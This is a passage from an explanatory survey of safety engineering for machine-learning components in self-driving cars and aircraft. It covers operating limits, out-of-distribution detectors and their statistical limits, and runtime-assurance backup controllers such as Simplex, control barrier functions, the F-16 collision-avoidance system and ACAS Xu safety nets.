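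The other recall concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, it followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. A map could not have prevented this collision, because an officer may direct traffic at any junction at any time. Developers have to make the system handle a hazard that can appear anywhere in the domain.

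### How narrow the limits should be

Narrow limits reduce both exposure to dangerous conditions and the amount of testing required. If an operator rules out three of ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain or darkness, the number of combinations to test falls from 1,024 to 128. The reduction is especially large for rare conditions. For a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands in fog, the zero-failure bound requires about 3,000 demands in fog without a failure. If one demand in 1,000 occurs in fog, a fleet would need about three million demands in ordinary operation to collect that many. An operator who excludes fog does not need these tests, as long as the system is actually kept from operating in fog.

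Tighter operating limits make a service less useful. SFist (2026) reported that during the freeway pause in May, Waymo customers could not travel by freeway to San Francisco's airport over the holiday weekend. The November halt affected only some of Waymo's customers, because the company had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

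A limit can also move risk elsewhere. Taxis barred from freeways can still make many of the same trips on city streets, where they meet more pedestrians and cyclists. Collisions there tend to happen at lower speeds but may be more frequent, so a regulator would have to compare the risks of the two routes to know whether a freeway ban makes a journey safer.

Excluding a condition can also make it harder to gather the evidence for allowing it later. A fleet that never drives in fog collects no data on how it would perform there. Waymo addresses this problem on freeways by continuing to test with trained specialists behind the wheel. This produces evidence without relying on the software alone, although the specialists' interventions make it harder to know what the car would have done by itself.

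Cars also reach narrower limits more often, and every crossing during a trip forces the car to stop or change its route. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars operates in a city with 100 light showers a year, each lasting an hour. If the cars keep driving and crash once per 100,000 hours in light rain, the fleet has one such crash a year. If the operator forbids driving in rain, the same showers interrupt 100,000 trips. If one interruption in 50,000 leads to a crash, perhaps because a car stops in a bad place, the limit causes two crashes a year and prevents one. If the crash rate in rain were ten times higher, the same limit would prevent ten crashes and still cause two.

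Operators can avoid many of these interruptions by checking conditions before a trip begins. A fleet that stays at the depot whenever rain is forecast will lose more working hours than one that stops only when rain starts, but it will strand far fewer passengers.

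## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

A self-driving car that stays within its operating limits can still encounter something absent from its training data, such as a horse-drawn carriage on a permitted street. Engineers therefore add a monitor that checks for unfamiliar inputs and raises an alarm before the system acts on a prediction that may be wrong. These monitors are hard to build and test because nobody has examples of everything missing from the data.

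### What counts as unfamiliar

An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that the training data did not represent. It may show a new type of object (a semantic shift) or a known object under new conditions (a covariate shift), such as a cyclist in fog when every training image was taken in clear weather. Errors on other inputs have different causes and need different remedies.

| Input to a pedestrian detector | Example | Remedy |
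|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution | A person in a carnival costume, when no training image shows one | Detect it, then collect examples |
| Hard but familiar | A person 200 metres away at dusk | Use a better sensor or move closer |
| Rare but familiar | A wheelchair user, shown in 20 of a million training images | Collect more examples |
| Adversarial | A person wearing a pattern designed to make the network miss them | Train and test against such attacks |

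The boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs is unclear in practice. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs in three steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%. These figures don't show at which step the photographs became out-of-distribution.

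### Novelty and error

Guérin and colleagues argue that a safety monitor should detect when a network is about to make an error, and that an input's novelty is only a rough indicator of this. A network often handles an unfamiliar input correctly, in which case rejecting the input gains nothing. Networks also make mistakes on familiar inputs, which a novelty detector will accept.

To measure the second problem, they imagined a perfect novelty detector and calculated how many of a network's errors it would catch. In at least half of their tests with new types of object, it would have missed more than 7% of the errors. It would have missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones.

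A novelty detector could miss a far larger share of errors in service than in these tests, because unfamiliar inputs are much rarer in service. Suppose one input in 1,000 shows a new type of object, and the network errs on 5% of familiar inputs. Among 1,000 inputs, the network will make about 50 errors on familiar inputs and one on the new object. A perfect novelty detector would catch only the error on the new object, which is about 2% of all errors.

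That one error may still matter more than the others. Engineers can measure the 5% error rate beforehand and design the rest of the system to tolerate it, but they have no measured error rate for an object they have never tested. A safe system therefore needs to detect both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors.

### Highest class probability

Most detectors compute a score for each input and raise an alarm if it crosses a threshold. The simplest uses the network's own confidence. A classifier first gives every class a raw score z, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

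probability of class k = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The sum runs over all classes. The detector raises an alarm if the highest probability is below a threshold. The following figures are invented for a network whose only classes are aeroplane, cat and truck, with an alarm threshold of 0.9.

| Image | Raw scores (aeroplane, cat, truck) | Highest probability | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 1, 5, 0 | 0.98 | no |
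| Blurred cat | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 | 0.40 | yes |
| Dog | 1, 4, 0 | 0.94 | no |

The detector misjudges novelty in the last two rows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the highest class probability measures doubt about which known class is right. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a model that knows only cats and trucks can confidently label a dog as a cat because it looks more like a cat than a truck. This simple method is still competitive on standard benchmarks.

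### Distance in the network's feature space

Before its final step, a network reduces each image to a list of numbers called features. A detector can compare the features of a new image with those of the training images. The *Mahalanobis distance* does this by measuring how far the new features are from the average of each known class, relative to how much the features normally vary. The squared distance to the nearest class is

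d² = min over classes c of (f − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)ᵀ

Here f is the list of features of the new image, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each feature's difference from the class average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.

Suppose cats average 2 on one feature, with a standard deviation of 1, and 6 on another, with a standard deviation of 2. An image with features (5, 6) has a squared distance of (3/1)² = 9 from the cat average. An image with features (2, 9) has a squared distance of (3/2)² = 2.25. Both images differ from the average by 3 units, but the first is much more unusual for a cat.

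Li and colleagues tested the distance method on a network they had trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, using dogs as the unfamiliar images. They measured performance by the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The method reached only 0.537 because the network's features for dogs and cats largely overlapped.

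### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task, for example from different random starting values. Where the training data determine the answer, the networks tend to agree. On an unfamiliar input, they may generalise differently. The table gives invented probabilities of "pedestrian" from five networks.

| Image | Five probabilities | Average | Standard deviation |
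|---|---|---|---|
| Distant figure at dusk | 0.50, 0.45, 0.55, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Person in a carnival costume | 0.95, 0.10, 0.85, 0.05, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

An ensemble's average prediction can be the same for a hard but familiar image and an unfamiliar one, but its models disagree more on the unfamiliar one. The National Academies recommend ensembles or Bayesian methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could reduce.

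Running an ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one. The networks can also all give the same wrong answer, since they were trained on the same task and data. Li and colleagues conclude that ensembles do not solve the basic problem, because networks whose training never required them to distinguish dogs from cats may not do so, however many are trained.

### SafeML and windows of recent inputs

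A change in conditions may be too slight to notice in a single image but clear in a hundred. SafeML, a method introduced by Aslansefat and colleagues, compares the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training data. One way to measure the difference is the *Wasserstein distance*. For two equally large sets of single numbers, it takes three steps:

1. Sort both sets.
2. Pair the lowest with the lowest, the next with the next, and so on.
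3. Average the differences within the pairs.

If four training images have brightness values of 40, 50, 60 and 70, and four recent ones have 45, 52, 65 and 90, the differences are 5, 2, 5 and 20. The distance is the average of these differences, 8.

To test whether a distance of 8 is unusual, the method repeatedly draws random samples from the training data and measures their distance from the full set. If 4 of 1,000 samples are at least as far away as the recent images, the p-value is 0.004. This is below a threshold of 0.01, so the monitor would raise an alarm.

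In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) apply the same calculation to single images in a traffic-sign reader for vehicles driving in a convoy. They compare an image's red, green and blue values with the training data and treat the reading as unreliable if the p-value for any colour is 0.01 or lower. Even if each p-value is accurate, three tests at 1% can produce false alarms on up to 3% of images like the training data.

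Comparing a window of inputs with the training data reveals gradual changes better than sudden ones. If haze brightens every image by 5 units, the distance from otherwise matching training data rises by 5, whereas a single image that is 80 units too bright in a window of 100 raises it by at most 0.8. Successive frames from one familiar street also resemble each other more than random training images do, so the test may report a shift just because the car has stayed on that street.

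The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) covers two more types of detector. In one, a network learns to reconstruct familiar inputs, and a large reconstruction error suggests that an input is unfamiliar. In the other, developers generate artificial unfamiliar examples and use them to sharpen the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Conformal prediction

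Conformal prediction produces a set of possible labels instead of a single answer, with a guarantee that the set contains the true label with a chosen probability, such as 99%. A simple version works as follows:

1. Set aside 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. Record the probability that the network gives to the correct label of each image.
3. Find the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. Suppose it is 0.08.
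4. For a new image, list every label with a probability of at least 0.08.

If the network assigns a new image a probability of 0.85 for "pedestrian", 0.12 for "cyclist" and 0.03 for "post", the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}. A system could abstain and act more cautiously whenever the set contains more than one label.

If the new image comes from the same distribution as the other 999, the probability the network assigns to its true label is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. The set omits the true label only if that probability is among the ten lowest, which happens 1% of the time. This guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, but a poor network will produce larger sets and abstain more often.

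The 1% is a share of all inputs, so if the system answers only 20% of the time, up to 5% of its answers could be wrong without violating the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If fog makes up 1% of the inputs, the sets could omit the true label in every foggy image and still meet the guarantee.

When conditions change, the new image is no longer equally likely to have each rank. If the 999 calibration images all show daytime scenes, the sets may omit the true label for far more than 1% of nighttime images. Like confidence scores, the sets therefore need calibration data that match the conditions after deployment, as the National Academies point out.

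The problem is worse for a new type of object, because no prediction set can contain a label the network doesn't have. Shown a horse-drawn carriage, a network without that label may confidently return {truck}. Conformal prediction therefore cannot replace a novelty detector. Engineers can use the same ranking to set a novelty detector's false-alarm rate on familiar inputs, but they cannot guarantee a detection rate this way because the calculation includes no unfamiliar inputs.

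### How well monitors work on runway images

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against declared operating limits. An input monitor flagged images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or number of edges. A feature monitor compared the network's internal values with those it produced for correct detections in the training data.

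The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. The team counted an answer as correct only if the network's box around the runway closely matched the true one. They then added artificial fog, blur and noise. The following rates are calculated from their results.

| Images | Network wrong | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct answers rejected | Feature monitor: errors caught | Feature monitor: correct answers rejected |
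|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Moderate frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

On ordinary images, the input monitor was hardly better at finding errors than rejecting a fifth of the images at random. The feature monitor did better on these images, but on images with heavy noise it rejected 46% of the correct answers and only 6% of the wrong ones. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images before using a feature monitor.

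Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the network's errors on ordinary images and rejected 39% of its correct answers. They rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The network was wrong on 17.7% of the images they accepted, compared with 20.2% of images without a monitor. The combined gain is therefore weak evidence for Dario and colleagues' view that the monitors complement each other.

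The heavy-fog results look better if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs. The training images contained no fog, and the input monitor rejected 95% of foggy images. The network would have handled most of them correctly, so the monitor was nearly useless for detecting errors. Dario and colleagues defend these rejections by arguing that such conditions are rare, but they concede that the monitors reject too many usable images for a safety-critical system. They chose simple methods to illustrate their categories, so better monitors may be possible.

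### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better detector can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs and 1% of familiar ones. The table shows the expected counts for 100,000 inputs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Familiar | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
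| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

That is about 11 alarms per 1,000 inputs, of which one is real. Catching every unfamiliar input would raise the share of real alarms only from 8.7% to 9.1%. To make half of the alarms real, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1%.

Benchmarks can hide this problem because they contain many more unfamiliar inputs than ordinary service does. If half the inputs in a test were unfamiliar, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. In tests that included whole collections of unfamiliar images, Guérin and colleagues reported that 68% of one monitor's alarms corresponded to real errors. That share would be lower in ordinary service, where errors are likely to be rarer.

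False alarms also add up across components and over time. The National Academies want every learned component to have its own novelty detector, and they show a typical self-driving car with eight vision components. If each detector has an independent false-alarm rate of 1%, at least one will raise a false alarm 7.7% of the time. At the same rate, a detector that checks ten camera images a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring alarms on three successive images would help, but less than if errors were independent, because errors in successive images tend to cluster.

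### Features that the network never learned

The National Academies explain that a detector may be unable to separate a new object from a familiar one at any threshold, because a network learns only the features that help with its training task. If the new object differs in some other respect, the network may give it the same features as the familiar one. Any detector that uses only those features must then give both the same score.

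Li and colleagues measured how well the features of four networks trained on ImageNet distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained a simple classifier on these features using labelled examples of both kinds of image, an advantage no real detector has. Even so, the classifier could not clearly separate the two on difficult datasets.

Many of the features that separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs are hard to identify in advance. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features for a given unfamiliar dataset raised the distance method's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, the combinations that best revealed new types of object made the detector worse at spotting unfamiliar textures and wildlife photographs.

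Developers can test a detector by withholding some types of object from training and measuring how many it catches, but as with checks on operating limits, the result holds only if the test examples are representative. The National Academies point out that nobody can check before deployment whether they represent the novel inputs that will appear later. Developers may also be tempted to train the component on any unfamiliar examples they collect, which improves it but leaves fewer examples for testing the detector.

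### Impossibility results

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone. They called detection learnable if some algorithm's average loss approaches the best that its class of detectors can achieve as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

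Detection has been proved not to be learnable if every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs is allowed. The problem is that a familiar and an unfamiliar object can produce the same image. Suppose dark, shapeless images make up 1% of familiar inputs, and 10% of the inputs in service are unfamiliar. If half of the unfamiliar inputs are also dark and shapeless, then 5% of all inputs are unfamiliar images of this kind and only 0.9% are familiar ones, so a detector should reject such images. If none of the unfamiliar inputs look like this, it should accept them. The training data contain only familiar inputs and are the same in both cases, so no algorithm can tell from them which rule to use.

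Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even without such overlaps, under fairly mild conditions on the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the result by removing those conditions and letting the required number of examples depend on the distributions. Any finite set of examples still leaves infinitely many possible boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved similar results for a different performance measure, the AUROC.

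These theorems rule out a detector that works for all unknown distributions, but not one that works on some unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues advise developers to design different detectors for different situations.

### What developers can still do

Developers can restrict the kinds of unfamiliar input that a detector has to recognise. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a fixed distance from all familiar ones. A detector that accepts only inputs within that distance of a training example will then never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

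Developers can need an enormous number of examples. If they describe each image by eight numbers and divide the range of each into ten parts, they have 100 million cells to fill. They also have to justify the assumed distance, which is difficult when a new object closely resembles a known one. The National Academies suggest a more practical restriction, in which designers list the ways objects are likely to vary, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles, and collect or generate examples of each kind of variation.

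Independent sensors such as lidar can help where the camera network lacks the necessary features. If lidar detects something solid where the camera system reports clear road, the disagreement is a reason to raise an alarm, even if no software can classify the object. This helps less when a common cause such as heavy fog impairs both sensors. Dario and colleagues also note that complex vision tasks often have no straightforward alternative to a neural network.

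Many false alarms can also be acceptable if the system's response to them is mild. The National Academies give the example of a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car can slow down, move closer and turn up its headlights, which may let the camera system recognise the object. If the object is new and looks able to move, the car should leave a wide margin around it. A detector with ten false alarms for every real one may be acceptable if each alarm delays the car by a few seconds, but not if each one triggers an emergency stop on a motorway.

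## Backup controllers that overrule the learned one

An alarm makes a system safer only if something responds to it. A *backup controller*, a program simple enough to verify by conventional methods, can do this. The learned component drives or flies until a monitor detects that it is about to put the system in danger, and then the backup controller takes over. Engineers can therefore use a learned component that they cannot verify, as long as the monitor switches control while the backup controller can still return the system to safety.

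### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this idea in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. His design, called Simplex, combines a capable controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple one that engineers have verified, and logic that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, writes that the system keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the capable one.

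Sha illustrated the principle with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that may contain mistakes and a slow one she has proved correct. The system runs the fast program first and checks its output. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, the system runs the slow one instead. The final output is correct however bad the fast program is, because only the check and the slow program need to be right.

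A steering command is harder to check before use than a sorted list, because its effects appear only after the vehicle has moved. The monitor therefore has to predict whether the backup controller could still recover if the learned controller kept control a moment longer.

Car engineers use a similar design called doer/checker/fallback. In the version Salako and Muhammad describe, the doer is the main driving software, which turns camera, lidar and radar data into a planned path. The checker examines the doer's intermediate results and its plan. A selector then approves the plan, rejects it or switches to a simpler fallback.

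Aviation engineers call the approach *runtime assurance*. The standards body ASTM International covers it in document F3269. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the 2021 edition and its predecessor were the first certification recommendations for such systems. The paper describes runtime assurance as the most likely way to certify advanced controllers in the near term.

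The monitor and backup controller work the same way whatever the main controller is, so engineers don't have to verify them again when the main controller changes, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. This is a large advantage for learned components, because retraining can otherwise make earlier tests obsolete. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller. A car whose backup controller took over every few minutes would be useless, and each takeover is another chance for the backup to fail.

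### Deriving a switching boundary

The latest safe moment to switch depends on how far the vehicle travels before it stops. If it moves at speed v, its brakes act after t seconds and it then slows at a steady rate a, the stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

Pai's warning system for taxiing aircraft is a realistic example. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.43 metres per second (30 knots), the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second squared. At top speed, the aircraft covers 15.43 × 3 = 46.3 metres before the pilot brakes and another 15.43² / 12 = 19.8 metres before it stops, about 66 metres in total. If the No Entry sign comes into range at 85 metres, the system has 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to detect it and warn the pilot. To collect 12 images in that time, it has to process about ten a second.

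A system that braked by itself would not need the pilot's three seconds. The table assumes that automatic brakes act after half a second.

| Taxi speed | Distance needed with a pilot | Distance needed with automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 17.1 m | 4.6 m |
| 10 m/s | 38.3 m | 13.3 m |
| 15.43 m/s | 66.1 m | 27.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 93.3 m | 43.3 m |

At 20 metres per second, a warning at 85 metres would come too late for the pilot, but automatic brakes would still have two seconds to spare. With automatic braking, though, a false alarm would stop the aircraft without anyone's consent, so engineers need stronger evidence that the detector is right. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) suggests development assurance level A or B for a sign detector that helps control an autonomous aircraft, but the first issue of aviation's draft standard for learned components only goes up to level C, which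 is less strict.

The monitor also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it checks once a second, an aircraft moving at 15.43 metres per second travels 15.4 metres before the next check, so the monitor must start braking at 27.6 + 15.4 = 43 metres. With ten checks a second, it can start braking at 29 metres. Both figures assume that the learned controller doesn't accelerate the aircraft between checks. If it could, the monitor would have to switch earlier.

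### Safe sets

Each distance in the table marks a boundary between states from which the aircraft can stop in time and states from which it can't. The states on the safe side form the *safe set*. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish it from the *constraint set*, which contains every state that breaks no rule at that moment. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 mph is in the constraint set because it hasn't hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes could stop it in time.

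A safe set has to be *forward invariant* under the backup controller, which means a system that starts inside the set never leaves while that controller is running. If the monitor always hands over control before the system leaves the set, the backup controller can keep it there indefinitely, so the safety of the whole system doesn't depend on the learned controller's decisions.

An aircraft's state has many more variables than distance and speed, so engineers rarely have a simple formula for its safe set. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead simulate a backup manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state. They count that state as safe if the simulated aircraft stays within all its limits for a set time and ends in a condition already known to be safe, such as level flight. This test can reject some safe states, because a different manoeuvre might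 have succeeded.

### Control barrier functions

A simple switch gives the learned controller full authority up to the boundary and none beyond it. A *control barrier function* lets engineers restrict commands more gradually. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Every command has to satisfy the inequality

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The system may approach the boundary, but the permitted rate of approach shrinks in proportion to the remaining margin. On the boundary h is zero, so it must not decrease.

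For an aircraft with automatic brakes that act at once, h can be the distance that would remain in front of the sign after a full stop, d − v² / (2a). If b is the current rate of braking, then dh/dt = −v + v × b / a, and the inequality becomes

b ≥ a × (1 − α × h / v)

The table gives the minimum braking for an aircraft at 15.43 metres per second, with α = 0.5 per second.

| Distance to the sign | Margin h | Minimum braking |
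|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 40.2 m | none |
| 50 m | 30.2 m | 0.1 m/s² |
| 40 m | 20.2 m | 2.1 m/s² |
| 30 m | 10.2 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 19.8 m | 0 m | 6.0 m/s² |

A *safety filter* applies the permitted command closest to the learned controller's own. At 40 metres, it would leave a command to brake at 3 metres per second squared unchanged, but replace a command of 1 with one of 2.1. With a larger α, the filter would intervene later and brake more sharply.

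The brakes in this example can always satisfy the inequality, because inside the safe set it never requires deceleration of more than 6 metres per second squared. Finding a function that never requires more than the controls can deliver is difficult for a machine with many interacting limits.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis calculates every state a system could reach from a range of starting states, given a range of commands and disturbances. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 15 to 16 metres per second, and its brakes take up to half a second to act and then slow it by 5 to 6 metres per second squared. In the worst case, it needs 16 × 0.5 + 16² / 10 = 33.6 metres to stop. If the sign is farther away than that, the aircraft will stop before reaching it for any values within these ranges.

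The calculation becomes much harder as the number of variables grows. A grid with 100 values for each variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. Some tools save time by enclosing the reachable states in a larger region with a simpler shape. The system is safe if that region contains no dangerous state, but it may still be safe if the region does contain one, because the system might never reach that state.

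### What the guarantees assume

| Method | Physical model | Disturbances | Sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch based on stopping distance | The brakes are at least as strong as assumed | Slopes, wind and ice cost no more than the margin | Errors in distance and speed are smaller than the margin |
| Basic control barrier function | The equations correctly predict how each command changes h | None that the equations omit | The measured state is correct |
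| Reachability analysis | The real machine behaves like one of those modelled | Every disturbance is within the stated range | The true starting state is within the stated range |

Modest errors can invalidate a guarantee. If wet tarmac halves the taxiing aircraft's deceleration to 3 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs 86 metres to stop with a pilot, more than the 85 metres available. If the camera system overestimates distance by 10%, a sign that appears to be 85 metres away is really at 77 metres, and the time for detection falls from 1.2 to 0.7 seconds.

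Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from its model. Engineers can allow for this by including ranges of uncertainty in the model, as in the reachability example. Wider ranges make the safe set smaller, so the backup controller intervenes more often.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In autumn 2014, the US Air Force began using a runtime assurance system called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16 fighters. On these aircraft, the main controller is a human pilot. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the aircraft until the wings are level and pulls up.

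In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The cockpit warnings and his instructor's radio calls had no effect. The automatic system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, little more than three seconds from impact at that rate of descent.

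*Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports that the system had saved eight pilots and seven aircraft by 2019. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* puts the total at 13 pilots in 12 aircraft by 2023. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, though there is little room for doubt when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The totals don't show how often the system intervened unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash.

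Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and an unwanted automatic pull-up could disrupt a mission and make them distrust the system. Its designers therefore made it wait until after a human pilot would have acted. The automatic manoeuvre can begin very late and still succeed because it involves no human reaction time.

The system contains no machine learning. Its record is good evidence that a simple backup controller can rescue an aircraft when the main controller fails, but its task has an unusually clear danger and a standard escape.

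### Flight tests of a barrier-function system

Singletary and colleagues tested a more flexible design on VISTA, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for research. Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with that of the backup controller:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot flies normally. The value of λ rises as the aircraft approaches the boundary of its safe set, and at λ = 1 the backup controller has full control. Guardrails relies on the theory of control barrier functions, but blending avoids some calculations that become too slow for a detailed model of an aircraft.

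In five flights at Edwards Air Force Base, Singletary and colleagues tested the controller in 14 scenarios with limits on altitude, location and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its limits in every scenario, even when the pilot tried to exceed them. The team believes these were the first tests of such a controller on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

Fourteen successes are far too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the scenarios had been random samples of normal flying, the result would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 19% at 95% confidence. Deliberate attempts to break the limits made the tests more informative than ordinary flights. But a human pilot was the main controller in all of them, and a learned controller might steer the aircraft into states that no test pilot tried.

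### A neural network with a safety net

ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, shows how a backup can protect against errors in a neural network. It selects one of five instructions: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers computed the best instruction for each type of encounter in advance and stored the results in large tables.

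The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for older aircraft computers. Neural networks that imitate them need only about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), but they sometimes give different instructions. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 most widely used networks with the tables. The networks gave the same instruction in 92% to 99% of the states that required no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those that required a turn. Some of these errors may be harmless, since the comparison counts even a weak left turn in place of a strong one as an error.

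Simulation alone cannot rule out such errors. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that even 1.5 million simulated encounters would not prove that a network has no faults, because its inputs vary continuously. They developed software that can prove some properties of a network for a whole range of inputs.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, used such software to decide where a network needs a backup. Their method has four steps:

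1. Divide the possible encounters into small boxes whose corners are entries in the original tables.
2. For each box, calculate which instructions the network could give anywhere inside it.
3. If the tables could give all the same instructions there, leave the box to the network. Otherwise, store the original table entries for that box in a *safety net*.
4. In flight, use the safety net if the encounter falls in a stored box, and the network if it doesn't.

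The network never handles boxes where the software failed to verify it. The monitor is simple because it only looks up the current box in a list.

Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only aircraft with no vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes to check. A fast verification tool took about 15 minutes, and slower tools then needed 48 to 63 hours for the boxes it had left undecided. If the speeds varied, there would be about 36.8 million boxes, 121 times as many. At the same pace, the slower tools would need at least eight months.

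In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) used a check that needed less computation on simplified horizontal and vertical systems. They compared the networks with the original tables at every grid point and stored each disagreement.

| System | Grid points checked | Network correct | Total size with safety net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 4.8 MiB |
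| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 223 MiB |

Both systems would fit on a current flight computer with 512 megabytes of memory, and each decision takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second. A less accurate network would be just as safe on the grid, but its safety net would use more memory. The safety net takes up almost all of the vertical system's memory, even though the network is wrong at only one grid point in 45.

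The guarantee of complete accuracy applies only at the grid points. Real encounters fall between them, and the software rounds each one to the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates. The horizontal version also assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full system could have up to 10,000 times as many states, so they present their results as a demonstration of the method.

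Matching the original tables makes an aircraft safe only if the tables are right. Boniol and colleagues tested the tables against ten properties that earlier researchers had proposed for verifying the networks. Four of the properties, including several that those researchers had proved for some of the networks, failed in at least one table. Boniol and colleagues do not decide whether the tables or the properties should count as correct.

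They also question whether the system needs a neural network. They compressed each 944-megabyte table into a diagram of yes-or-no decisions that takes up at most 2.8 megabytes and always gives the same instruction as the table. The diagrams don't store the scores of the other instructions, so they can handle only one approaching aircraft at a time. Where that is enough, an exact diagram seems preferable to a network that needs a backup controller.

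### A verified controller with a wrong picture

A backup controller acts on a description of its surroundings, such as the distance to an obstacle, and even a verified controller can act wrongly if that description is wrong. When Pai's network misses a No Entry sign, a monitor that relies on the same network has no distance to the sign to compare with the switching boundary, so it will let the aircraft continue.

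The aviation systems mostly avoid this problem. An F-16's instruments measure its height and speed, and Christensen and colleagues assume that every aircraft broadcasts its position. A car usually has to use camera, radar or lidar data to work out what is in front of it.

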